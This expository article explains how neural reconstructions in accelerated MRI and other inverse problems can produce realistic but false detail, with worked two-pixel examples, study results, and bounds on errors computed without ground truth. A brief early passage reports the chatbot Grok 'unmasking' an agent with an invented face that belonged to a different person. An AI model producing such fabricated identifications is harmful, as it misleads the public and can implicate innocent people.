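# Overseeing machine reconstructions of evidence when no ground truth exists

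## What a machine reconstruction is and why it can look right and be wrong

A reconstruction is an image, text or description that a computer calculates from incomplete or noisy data about something that nobody has seen directly. Hospitals make them every day. Most modern medical scanners record signals, which an algorithm turns into an image of the body (Imaging Technology News, 2022). Astronomers do the same with radio waves from around a black hole, and papyrologists with X-ray scans of scrolls too fragile to open. The algorithm is now often a neural network, which learns from thousands of earlier examples what such objects usually look like. The network can use what it has learned to fill gaps in the data, which allows faster scans and lower radiation doses, but it can also fill a gap with something that looks entirely natural and is wrong.

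A crude version of this mistake spread on social media in January 2026. An immigration agent had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent was masked in eyewitness videos, and X users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent. Grok produced a picture of an uncovered face, which NPR (2026) published alongside the original. PolitiFact reported that the face was a different person's. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told NPR that AI enhancement can produce an image that is clear but "devoid of reality" for identifying anyone. The cameras had recorded nothing under the mask, so Grok could only fill in that part of the face from what it had learned about other faces.

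### Two pixels and one reading

In a simple example, an object has two pixels with true brightness 9 and 1, written (9, 1). These values are the *ground truth*, the real state of the thing observed, known independently of any reconstruction. The scanner records only their sum, 10. The rule "add the pixels" is the *forward model*, the known rule that gives the data a particular object would produce in the instrument. A neural network trained only on evenly lit objects receives the 10 and returns (5, 5). Its learned assumption that objects are evenly lit is a *prior*, meaning whatever a method assumes or has learned about likely objects before it receives the data.

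The obvious check is to put (5, 5) back through the forward model. The sum is 10, exactly what the scanner recorded. This agreement between the recorded data and the data that the reconstruction would have produced is *data consistency*, and here it is perfect. The reconstruction is nevertheless wrong by (4, -4), the truth minus the output. Those two numbers add up to zero, so the scanner has no way of registering them. Every change of this kind, adding some amount to one pixel and taking it from the other, belongs to the *null space*, the set of changes to an object that leave the measured data unchanged. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, write the general case as

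g = Hθ + n,

where θ is the object, H the forward model, g the data and n the *noise*, the random disturbance in the readings. The null space contains every θ for which Hθ = 0. In the example H is the row (1 1), and the null space is every multiple of (1, -1).

Real instruments have the same problem on a larger scale. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), a mathematical analysis of linear systems with fewer readings than unknowns, notes that any such system has a null space of at least one dimension. If an image has 65,536 pixels and the instrument takes a quarter as many readings, the image can change in at least 49,152 independent directions without affecting the data.

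Repeating the measurement does not help. A thousand readings of the sum would average away the noise and fix the total very precisely at 10, but (5, 5) would still fit as well as before. Exposing the error takes a different measurement, such as the difference between the two pixels. That difference is 8 for the true object and 0 for the reconstruction, so a single reading is enough to show the reconstruction is wrong and, together with the sum, to determine the values of both pixels.

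Noise makes the boundary of the null space less sharp than this suggests. Suppose the scanner had a second channel that recorded one hundredth of the difference, 0.08 for the true object, while noise typically moved each reading by 0.2. The noise would then hide the difference, even though the scanner recorded it. Bhadra and colleagues therefore group such barely measured components with the strictly invisible ones in a "generalized" null space. Noise also loosens the consistency check, because a reconstruction passes if its predicted data match the actual data to within the noise.

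If the true object is (9, 1) and the output is (5, 5), the error is an *omission*: the reconstruction has lost the real bright spot. If the true object is (5, 5) and the output is (9, 1), the error is a *hallucination*, a realistic, meaningful feature that the object does not have. The two errors are the same size, and the scanner can't detect either. Varun Kelkar told Imaging Technology News that hallucinations can range from a trivial flaw at the edge of a tissue to an entire false fold of the brain.

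### What the prior contributes

Bayes' rule shows how much of such an output comes from the data. The odds after a measurement equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one candidate object than under the other. If 95% of past objects were even, like (5, 5), and 5% had a bright spot, like (9, 1), the odds between these two candidates are 95 to 5 before the scan. Both candidates give a sum of 10, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 95 to 5 after the scan. The scan determines the object's total brightness but provides no evidence about whether it has a bright spot, so the output's answer to that question comes entirely from past objects.

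This is a general result. *Likelihood-informed dimension reduction for nonlinear inverse problems* (2014) sets out how *likelihood-informed* methods in statistics split the unknown object into a part that the data update and a remainder for which the answer after the measurement is still the prior. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) describes the directions in this remainder as natural candidates for additional observations. In the example, that direction is the difference between the pixels.

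A method that always answers "even" will have a respectable accuracy of 95% over many objects, but it will omit the bright spots in the other 5%. If the method instead draws its answers at random in proportion to the odds, as some generative models roughly do, it will report a bright spot in about 5 of every 100 objects, with no information about which ones. On average, 4.75 of those reports will be hallucinations and only 0.25 will be correct, which is no improvement.

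All this assumes that the prior is correct for the population being imaged, which it may not be. Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 MRI images of adult brains, then gave it simulated, incomplete data from children's brains, which had also come from different scanners. On adult images, the network was visibly better than two methods that used no training images. On the children's images it lost that advantage, and false structures appeared in the part of the image that the data did not determine.

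### Realistic, consistent and false

Two checks are available to someone who has only the data and the output. The output should resemble a possible object, and it should fit the data. Each catches something in the two-pixel case:

| Output | Fits the reading of 10 | Possible object | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | no, the sum is 12 | yes | no |
| (12, -2) | yes | no, brightness cannot be negative | no |
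| (5, 5) | yes | yes | no |
| (9, 1) | yes | yes | yes |

Nothing in the first three columns separates (5, 5) from (9, 1).

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its definition of hallucination. Type I hallucinations are artefacts that a person can often recognise from the output alone, such as a distorted hand or, in the toy case, a negative brightness. Type II hallucinations are details that look reasonable in isolation and that a person can identify as false only by comparing them with the ground truth. Ordinary blur and random noise count as neither.

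They also ran a test that shows how hard Type II errors are to see. Three readers compared two reconstructions of each of 1,000 artificially blurred photographs of faces, one from a standard method and one from a modified version meant to hallucinate less. Without the original photograph, a majority of readers preferred the modified version in 7 cases and the standard one in 6, and had no preference in the other 987. With the original in view, they preferred the modified version in 25 cases and the standard one in 4. Most pairs were still ties, but nearly all of the evidence for the better method appeared only when readers could see the original. When the task was to fill a large square hole in the face, readers who could not see the original favoured the modified version by 68 to 6, with the other 926 pairs tied. The modified method scored worse on all three kinds of damaged face on a standard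 statistical measure of realism, which measures how well an output fits in among typical faces rather than how faithful it is to a particular face.

Making a reconstruction consistent with the data corrects only some of its errors. Bhadra and colleagues show that errors in the well-measured part of an image can be calculated from the data without the true object, so a method can correct them, for instance by forcing its output to agree with the readings. Calculating errors in the null-space part requires the true object, and forcing agreement with the readings leaves them unchanged. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that methods with perfectly consistent outputs can still hallucinate. They also use the forward model and a set of realistic examples to calculate how large the false details can be. Lowering that limit requires changing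 the measurement or narrowing the range of objects under consideration.

### Why the rare feature goes first

Like many unusual features, the bright spot in the example was one that somebody would want to know about. A tumour matters because most tissue is healthy, and a prior gives it little weight for the same reason. *Mind the Detail* (Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects fast MRI. Infinitely many images fit the data, but the usual practice is to compute only one, and an overconfident model may reconstruct healthy tissue whenever healthy tissue fits.

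A reconstruction can leave out a rare feature even when the data contain evidence for it. Suppose the odds are 95 to 5 that an object is evenly bright rather than having a bright spot, and a new measurement favours the spot by 10 to 1. The odds are now 95 to 50, so an evenly bright object is still more likely, at about 66%, and a method that returns the single most probable object still leaves out the spot.

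With continuous quantities the loss is gradual. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it. If r is the variance of a component among normal images divided by the variance of the noise in its measurement, and both the component and the noise follow bell curves, a reconstruction that weighs prior against data keeps only the fraction r/(1 + r) of any departure from normal. If the pixel difference typically varies by 4 among normal objects and noise typically shifts its measurement by 4 as well, then r is 1, and a measured difference of 8 shrinks to 4. The output, (7, 3), has lost half the anomaly but still agrees with the data to within the noise.

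Their remedy is to keep the reliably measured components at their measured values and let the generative model supply only the rest. They tested it with eight reconstruction methods on brain scans with real tumours and simulated fast acquisition. At one false alarm per four image slices, the share of tumours detected rose from 38.8% to 47.5%. So the prior had been suppressing evidence that was in the data, although more than half of the tumours were still missed at that false-alarm rate.

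*Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) found, however, that networks trained on images without pathologies reconstructed pathologies as accurately as networks trained on images with them, so rarity alone does not determine whether a feature is reconstructed correctly. The most likely way to reconcile this with the later results is that the prior matters less where the data determine a feature well, so the features at risk are small ones with weak signals.

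Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, counted the lesions that reconstruction erased and those it hallucinated. They took detailed brain scans of 29 people, in which an expert had marked 2,597 lesions, degraded them to imitate the thick slices of routine scanning, and used three methods to restore the detail. The methods hallucinated few lesions but erased many more. Of the lesions that software could find in the original scans, the best method lost 24% with 3 mm slices and 38% with 5 mm slices, mostly the smallest ones. Even so, more lesions were missed when the thick slices were left unrestored than with any of the three methods.

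Such a loss barely changes the usual quality scores. One of them, peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the squared error averaged over the whole image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would change this ratio by about 0.03 decibels, a negligible amount.

### When nobody can look at the original

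"No ground truth" can mean different things. Sometimes the truth is only unavailable for now, and another measurement would supply it. Iagaru and colleagues reproduce brain scans of two patients in which AI-assisted fast imaging had introduced what looked like abnormalities in the temporal lobes. Other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. Similarly, PolitiFact could check an AI-generated still of the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis against videos from several angles, which showed a phone in Pretti's hand, not his handgun. In such cases the main problem is knowing when to look again. Morshuis and colleagues propose generating several deliberately different images that all fit the data, so that a clinician can see where they differ and order further measurements.

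In other cases the truth exists but is very hard to get, or getting it destroys the object. A surgeon can remove tissue to confirm what a scan shows, but not from every patient, and a conservator who forces open a carbonised scroll may leave nothing to read. People can then check reconstructions against the truth in a few cases at most. Sometimes the truth is lost, as with the missing letters of a broken inscription or the details of a moment that only one poor camera recorded from far away.

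When the correct answer for a particular case can't be known, the main substitute is *validation*, which means testing a method on cases with known answers to estimate its reliability on the others. The test object may be a *phantom*, a manufactured or simulated object of known structure. Validation always assumes that the unknown case resembles the known ones, and this assumption is weakest for rare features. The problem is worse if the method was trained on *pseudo-labels*, which are labels taken from a model's own earlier predictions instead of from direct observation, because an early mistake can then look like evidence.

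People who supervise advanced AI face a related difficulty when they cannot judge a system's work unaided. Methods for supervising AI on such tasks are called *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Radiologists, judges and papyrologists already have to decide whether to rely on outputs they cannot compare with an original. How do they separate recovered signal from plausible invention, and where do their checks fail? Which of those checks would help someone supervise an AI system whose answers nobody can verify?

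## Accelerated MRI scans and false anatomy

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes images from radio signals that hydrogen nuclei in the body emit inside a strong magnet. Collecting the signals takes minutes, and the patient has to lie still, so hospitals would like to collect fewer of them and use software to estimate the rest. MRI is good for studying false detail because physicists know its forward model well and researchers can get close to the ground truth by collecting all the signals.

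### What the scanner measures

An MRI scanner excites nuclei with a radio pulse, then applies magnetic fields that vary across the body. Each reading measures how strongly the tissue matches one pattern of light and dark stripes, rather than the brightness of a single point. These stripe patterns are called *spatial frequencies*, and the grid of readings for all of them is *k-space*. Wide stripes carry overall brightness and contrast, while narrow ones carry edges and small details. Given the full grid, a standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform adds the stripes together to produce the image. An object of only two pixels, such as (9, 1), has two spatial frequencies, whose readings are the sum of the pixels and their difference.

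Scanners usually fill k-space line by line, so measuring only every second line roughly halves the scan time. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) shows a brain scan that took 3 minutes 38 seconds at standard speed and 45 seconds with roughly fivefold acceleration. Several small lesions were harder to see in the accelerated version.

Suppose a row of four pixels is truly (0, 8, 0, 0), and the scanner skips lines, measuring only every second spatial frequency. The two readings fix the sum of the first and third pixels, which is 0, and the sum of the second and fourth, which is 8. If software enters zeros for the missing readings, a step called *zero-filling*, the image comes out as (0, 4, 0, 4). The bright spot is half as strong as it should be, and an equally bright ghost appears half an image away, a fold-over effect called *aliasing*.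 The rows (0, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8) fit the readings equally well, so the difference between them lies in the null space.

Long before neural networks, hospitals had a partial remedy called *parallel imaging*. A scanner has several receiver coils, and each picks up nearby tissue more strongly. Suppose one coil receives the second pixel at full strength and the fourth at half strength, and another coil does the reverse. If they read 8 and 4, only a spot in the second pixel fits both readings. The method works less well where each coil picks up the two places almost equally. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, any error in the difference between the two readings doubles when the software calculates the difference between the pixels. With strengths of 1 and 0.9, it grows tenfold.

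### How a network fills the gaps

To train a reconstruction network, researchers take complete scans, delete some of the lines and adjust the network until its output resembles the complete image. A common design, the UNet, takes in the aliased image, condenses it through layers that cover increasingly large areas, and expands it into a clean one. The basic version does this in a single pass, and nothing forces the result to match the scanner's readings.

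Older methods build that agreement in. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, write the usual approach as a search for the image x that minimises

½‖y − Φx‖² + λR(x),

where y is the data and Φ the forward model. The first term grows as the image departs from the readings. R(x) is a penalty for images that the prior makes unlikely, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

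*Unrolled* networks keep this division of labour. They run a fixed number of rounds, each with a step towards the data and a step that the network has learned. The end-to-end VarNet, a widely used research design, updates its estimate of k-space in each round by the rule

new k = k − ηM(k − y) + G(k).

Here k is the current estimate, η is the step size, and G(k) is the network's learned correction. M is 1 wherever the scanner took a reading and 0 wherever it skipped one. If the scanner measured 8 at some point and the current estimate is 6, a step size of 0.5 moves the estimate to 7 before the learned correction. Where M is 0, only the learned correction can change the estimate. That correction uses information from the coils, because VarNet also estimates their sensitivities. But where the coil information doesn't determine the value, it comes from what the network learned in training. Even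 at measured points, the estimate matches the reading only approximately, because the last round also ends with a learned correction.

### Six networks and three tests

In 2019 these methods were still mostly research projects, and their results looked excellent. Antun, Renna and colleagues argued in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) that the methods were typically unstable, meaning a tiny change in the input could cause a large change in the image. The journal version, published in 2020, covered six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays. The four MRI networks used between 15% and 60% of the full data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions*.

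In the first test, the researchers searched for tiny worst-case changes to the input, which produced many kinds of artefact in the output. Anders Hansen, who led the work, told Physics World that a change too small to see could make a feature appear or vanish (*AI-reconstructed medical images can't be trusted*, 2020).

The second test added letters and playing-card symbols to the images, details that no network could have learned from images of the body. Only Deep MRI reproduced them properly. The other five networks blurred them to varying degrees or almost removed them. This directly tests whether a method will reproduce something its prior makes improbable, though a letter is much stranger in a scan than a small tumour.

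The third test changed the amount of data. With more readings, only one network improved, one stayed the same and three got worse, while the sixth could not accept a different sampling rate. More readings should help because they shrink the null space, but a network trained at one sampling rate probably learns to remove the aliasing typical of that rate, and extra data change the pattern. Collecting more data, the usual remedy for uncertainty, can therefore fail unless someone retrains the network.

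Researchers still disagree about how much the first test matters. Haller et al. consider such tailored noise "vanishingly unlikely" in a real scanner, and they point to studies in which learned reconstructions withstood it. Their objection deserves to be taken seriously because random noise spreads over all the readings. With 100,000 readings, any one pattern of disturbance receives on average a hundred-thousandth of the noise energy, whereas a worst-case search puts all of it into the most harmful pattern. But many patterns might be harmful, and the search does not measure how many. Buğday and colleagues conclude that the field has not reached a consensus, citing one study that found classical methods as vulnerable as networks to perturbations designed for them and another that found the networks resilient.

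Physics World reported in June 2020 that AI techniques for reconstructing accelerated MRI scans were not yet in clinical use. In November 2025, Haller et al. described commercial AI tools as rapidly entering routine practice, typically at twofold to fourfold acceleration.

### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

Later in 2020 a public competition, the fastMRI challenge, tested reconstruction on real scans, with no inputs designed to make it fail. Competitors rebuilt images from incomplete k-space data, and the organisers kept the complete scans for comparison. One of the scores was *structural similarity* (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images and averages the results. A score of 1 means the images are identical.

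In the 2020 contest, six radiologists judged the leading entries on how well they showed disease, which had received less attention in 2019. A new Transfer track tested whether models still worked on data unlike their training data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports a new best-performing model, but the radiologists had mixed opinions on both the Transfer track and the eightfold-acceleration track.

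The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) reports that many of the challenge's top-performing models produced hallucinations that their SSIM scores did not reflect. Some hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal. A radiologist has little chance of noticing such an error from the output, because normal-looking anatomy gives no reason for a closer check. The organisers could detect these errors only because they had the complete scans.

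Buğday and colleagues reproduce published examples of both kinds of error. In one, a network added a groove to the surface of a brain. In another, it removed the signs of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

### Provoking a false line

Buğday and colleagues then tried to cause a specific hallucination. They used brain and knee scans from the fastMRI dataset and pretrained UNet and VarNet networks. Their target image was the network's normal reconstruction with a short white line drawn in the middle. They searched for a very small change to the k-space data that would make the network output the line while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to make a reconstruction as inaccurate as possible, whereas this one aimed to add a chosen false detail and needed no complete scan for reference.

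To see whether the networks magnified the disturbance, the researchers made two comparisons. They compared the original and disturbed inputs after zero-filling, with no network involved, and then compared the two network reconstructions. The average results were:

| Network and scans | SSIM between inputs | SSIM between reconstructions | Normalised error between reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
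| UNet, single-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Practically identical inputs produced different reconstructions. VarNet was far more robust than the UNet on brain scans, as one might expect from a network that repeatedly checks its reconstruction against the measured data. On multi-coil knee scans, however, VarNet had the higher SSIM but also the larger normalised error, so its consistency steps did not protect it in every case.

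A short line covers a tiny fraction of an image and could not by itself lower the UNet's average SSIM on brain images to 0.68. The disturbance probably damaged other parts of those images too, so the figure is better evidence of general instability than of a neatly inserted false feature. The experiment also does not establish Buğday and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, because they searched for the disturbance instead of drawing it at random.

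They report that the quality scores of reliable reconstructions and of those with hallucinations overlapped almost completely, a finding with wider use. The differences in the table do not contradict this, because they come from comparing each disturbed reconstruction with an undisturbed version of the same scan, which a hospital would not have.

Like an erased small stroke, a false line barely changes a whole-image score, and the ordinary variation between scans hides the change. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a line 20 pixels long and 2 wide, too bright by a fifth of the full range, would lower a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels to about 34.8. If ordinary scans range from 32 to 38 decibels, nobody could identify the scan with the line by its score. A score restricted to the right few pixels would clearly show the line, but choosing those pixels requires knowing where the false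 feature is.

### Better images with new artefacts

The same mismatch between overall quality and local detail appears in hospital scans. Hakim and colleagues, at the university hospital in Bern, compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, commercial software from Siemens Healthineers. According to their results, as quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was improved or unchanged in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one series of images made with particular scanner settings). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, and in 27.3% artefacts were more pronounced.

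If the first two percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% must have had both new artefacts and equal or better quality. This is possible because overall quality depends mostly on noise and sharpness across the whole picture, while a new artefact counts even if it occupies one small patch. For example, an image with less noise everywhere and one false bright area in the brainstem belongs in both groups.

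In the manufacturer's guidance, *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, Zeller explains that Siemens trained the software to remove noise while built-in constraints keep it consistent with the raw data. Removing noise can make familiar artefacts stand out. Their positions also change with the acceleration factor, so artefacts such as ghosts from pulsing blood vessels can appear in unexpected places. Some of the "new" artefacts in Bern may therefore have been ordinary ones that the faster scan had moved.

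This affects how to read the 84.8%. The figure covers artefacts in general, many of which a radiologist might recognise at a glance, so it is not a rate of invented lesions, although Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. A case in Haller et al. shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a misleading image. An accelerated scan of the lower spine seemed to show a possible tumour, but a standard scan several days later looked normal. The reviewers suggest that the shorter scan settings had changed how the fluid around the nerves appeared, which could explain the finding without the software having invented anything.

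Hakim and colleagues also found that some structures, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum, had less clear borders. A plausible cause, which Zeller describes, is that parallel imaging amplifies noise more in some regions than in others and the software tends to smooth the noisy ones, which can blur fine detail. All three structures lie fairly deep in the head, where the coils' sensitivities to neighbouring tissue tend to be similar. The University of Bern's University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology concludes from the study that accelerated scanning preserved the visibility of lesions, but advises using it selectively, with particular caution in epilepsy screening and suspected brainstem disease.

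Siemens offers a check that does not need the ground truth. Its preview function reconstructs the same data with a conventional method, without the learned denoising. Zeller advises users to ask whether they would still make a clinical decision from that noisier image. If they would not, the settings are probably too ambitious. The preview shows how much of the final image's clarity comes from the learned denoising, but it cannot identify a particular false detail.

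### Checking one sequence against another

The false abnormalities in two patients' temporal lobes, mentioned earlier, came from the Bern study. They appeared on FLAIR images, which use a sequence that darkens fluid so that many brain lesions stand out. Other sequences, including detailed 3D imaging, ruled them out. Each sequence takes its own readings and responds to different tissue properties. A real lesion is present in the body during all of them, but a ghost that depends on one sequence's timing or sampling pattern will often vanish or move in the next.

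This comparison is stronger evidence when the two sequences are more independent. Suppose a real lesion would be visible on the second sequence 90% of the time and a false one would recur there 5% of the time. Seeing the lesion again then multiplies the odds that it is real by 18. If both sequences share a weakness, such as the same network and sampling pattern, a false lesion might recur half the time, and seeing it again multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Not seeing it on the second sequence would still multiply the odds that it is false by 5, compared with 9.5 when the sequences are more independent.

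Haller et al. expect radiologists to use this kind of reasoning without special training, becoming suspicious of a structure that does not look anatomical or that appears on only one slice or one type of image. This seems sound for large features. But a real lesion a few millimetres across may also appear on a single slice, and some lesions show well on only one type of sequence, so radiologists who follow this rule risk dismissing the small findings that matter most. The rule also helps only when the image contains something suspicious. When a reconstruction has removed a lesion, the radiologist sees normal tissue and has no particular reason to compare it with anything.

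### When readers reach the same diagnosis

Accelerated MRI can be worth using even if its images are imperfect, because shorter scans reduce movement and waiting lists, and some patients who cannot tolerate a full examination can get through a fast one. The direct evidence comes from studies in which radiologists read both accelerated and conventional images. *Interchangeability* studies measure whether readers disagree more when one sees the accelerated image and another the conventional one than when both see conventional images. Altmann and colleagues tested brain MRI this way in 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. AuntMinnie reports that the two methods were interchangeable on most quality measures, and that diagnostic confidence was higher for the accelerated images, which took a quarter of the time.

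That is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If acceleration hid one stroke in ten, the chance that all 79 would remain visible would be about 1 in 4,000. If it hid one in a hundred, that chance would be about 45%. A study of stroke patients also has little bearing on small metastases, which look different and occur in different people.

In many other studies, readers score image quality, which is weaker evidence of fidelity. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* compared images from complete data with reconstructions from half the data. One neuroradiologist, who read scans from 80 people, gave the reconstructions higher scores on several measures of quality and on the clarity of white matter. A second, who read scans from 21, saw no significant difference except in noise, where the images from complete data scored better. The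 reconstructions may well have been easier to read, but a score that can place them above the reference images cannot measure how faithfully they reproduce those images.

*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* tested Deep Resolve in 26 patients, with four neuroradiologists who did not know which method had produced each image. Average scores were slightly above neutral, but agreement among the readers was only 0.06 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lyo et al. infer from this inconsistency that the two methods are functionally equivalent. A simpler interpretation is that the scores were too unreliable to show much about whether the methods differ.

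When an accelerated scan changes a diagnosis, further evidence is needed to tell which image was right. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* found that accelerated scans after brain tumour surgery, at one magnet strength, occasionally changed individual readers' views of whether tumour remained. The readers strongly preferred the accelerated images, but it would take tissue samples or later scans to establish whether those images had revealed tumour or hidden it.

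Haller et al. asked vendors for published studies of their tools and received 93, covering more than 12,000 patients. Of these studies, 94% assessed visual quality, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions (22% for tools from scanner manufacturers). One study that examined small lesions found that accelerated MRI detected 92% of 94 brain metastases and was more likely to miss those smaller than 4 mm. Acceleration can also change software measurements. In another study, it increased the measured volume of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, by 4% in multiple sclerosis patients. Healthy people lose about 1% of brain volume a year and people with Alzheimer's disease about 3%, so the effect of switching scanning methods during a patient's follow-up could be mistaken for a change in the brain.

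Haller et al. judge that hallucinations are probably rare at twofold to fourfold acceleration, but acknowledge that few studies have investigated them. This is a reasonable estimate from experienced radiologists, but nobody has measured the rate well. The rate is hard to measure in routine use because the accelerated sequence normally replaces the standard one, leaving no standard scan for comparison.

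Their review includes one case where standard scans happened to be available for comparison. The first standard scan showed several very small probable metastases. They seemed to have disappeared on the follow-up scan, which was made with a commercial acceleration method, but the next standard scan showed them again.

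## How much false detail a measurement allows, calculated without the true image

Without a standard scan, we can't calculate the error in a particular reconstruction, but we can still calculate how large an error the measurement allows. Iagaru and colleagues use this idea in an audit that requires the recorded data, the forward model, the noise level and a collection of realistic objects, but not the true image.

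### Half the distance between two rivals

In the two-pixel example, both (9, 1) and (1, 9) fit the scanner's recorded sum of 10. The *feasible set* contains every realistic object that fits a given reading, allowing for noise. Its *diameter* is the greatest distance between two of its members. The *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter across all possible readings ("kernel" is another word for null space).

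The two objects differ by 8 in each pixel, so the straight-line distance between them is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. Call them x and x′, and call a method's output z. A detour through z cannot be shorter than the direct route from x to x′, a rule known as the triangle inequality:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖.

If z were less than 5.66 from both objects, the right-hand side would be less than 11.3, which is impossible. So every output is at least 5.66 from one of them, and the reading doesn't show which one is real. The output (5, 5) reaches this limit because it is 5.66 from each. The output (9, 1) is perfect if the object is (9, 1) and wrong by 11.3 if it is (1, 9).

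The argument applies to every possible method. *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) shows more generally that no method can have a worst-case error below half the worst-case kernel size. But the output with the smallest worst-case error may not be realistic. If every real object has one bright pixel, (5, 5) is a blur that resembles none of them. A method that must return a realistic object has to choose one, so its error could be the full 11.3.

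*Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) replaces the greatest distance with an average one, which gives a lower limit on average error. For linear forward models, it also offers a shortcut, which splits an object into a part that the readings determine and a part in the null space, then reverses the sign of the null-space part. The object (9, 1) is (5, 5) + (4, −4), so its mirror image is (5, 5) − (4, −4), or (1, 9). Every object therefore has a rival with the same readings, as long as its mirror image is also realistic.

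In a test on a kind of microscopy that locates single glowing particles, the average limit was 1.864 nanometres in the best of four set-ups, while the most accurate of four estimators had an error of 2.634 nanometres. With error measured as a root mean square, the best possible estimate is the average of all the feasible positions. A little algebra shows that the error of this estimate is √2 times the limit, apart from a tiny sampling correction, and 2.634 is 1.41 times 1.864. So the limit is valid, but no estimator could have reached it here or improved on the error of 2.634.

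### Which false details can get through

Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination as *detail transfer*, which occurs when the true object lacks some detail, the object would be realistic with that detail, and the output is close to the version with the detail and far from the true object. The detail can also be healthy tissue in place of a cyst, so their results cover omissions as well.

If a method's outputs are always consistent with the data, any detail it transfers must be almost invisible to the instrument. When noise moves the readings by less than ε, the detail cannot change them by more than 2ε, because the readings for the true object and for the output each lie within ε of the same data. With an ε of 0.2, the limit is 0.4, so a consistent method cannot invent a spot that would raise the sum of the two pixels by 0.5.

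If an output is both realistic and consistent with the measurement, it belongs to the feasible set. The true object does too, so the distance between them cannot exceed the set's diameter. Across all possible measurements, no false detail can be larger than the worst-case kernel size. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the method works.

Small hallucinations cannot be ruled out in the same way. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method with realistic outputs will transfer a detail of any given size below half the diameter, for some object in the feasible set, if its outputs for the reading are consistent and close together. By the half-distance argument, at least one feasible object is far from those outputs, and it could be the real one. The same happens if the method is so stable that noise barely changes its output. The theorem guarantees that such an object exists, but it does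 not show that the patient in the scanner is that object.

Researchers can also use simulated data to test for detail transfer without the true image. A consistent method with realistic outputs transfers a detail to a plain object when it accurately reconstructs the object *with* the detail over a range of noise that includes the data the plain object would have produced. High accuracy on one object can therefore cause a false detail on another.

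### Accuracy at the expense of stability

*The troublesome kernel* demonstrates this with a network trained at fivefold acceleration to recover a brain image with two artificial additions: a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that the readings recorded clearly. Given data from the plain brain, the network drew Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The brain produced the same data with or without Mickey Mouse, so a network that drew the figure in one case had to draw it in the other.

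If the two sets of data differ slightly, a network can separate them, but only by reacting strongly to a small difference. The two-pixel scanner's weak second channel, which records one hundredth of the difference, reads 0.08 for (9, 1) and −0.08 for (1, 9). A method that recovers both objects to within 0.2 must turn a change of 0.16 in the reading into a change of at least 10.9 in the image, an amplification of about 68. Noise of 0.2 is then enough to swap one object for the other. In general, if a method recovers x and x′ with errors below η, and their data differ by no more than η, the amplification is at least

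(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η,

which grows as η shrinks. So more accuracy on such a pair means less stability.

Training on noisy data makes a network more stable and less accurate. *The troublesome kernel* compares three networks that reconstructed images from about 17% of the full data. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Iagaru and colleagues point out that noisy training does not protect against hallucination, since very stable methods also transfer details.

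Good test scores do not rule out hallucinations. *The troublesome kernel* considers any method that has small errors on a finite set of images, even one that includes both the training and the test images. It proves that, where a null-space detail is available, infinitely many larger families of images contain that set and make the method hallucinate with high probability. It does not establish whether real brain scans form such a family. Another proof shows that random noise can trigger false details with a probability above zero, but that probability might be tiny, so the proof does not resolve the dispute over whether worst-case disturbances matter in real scanners.

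### Searching a dataset for a rival

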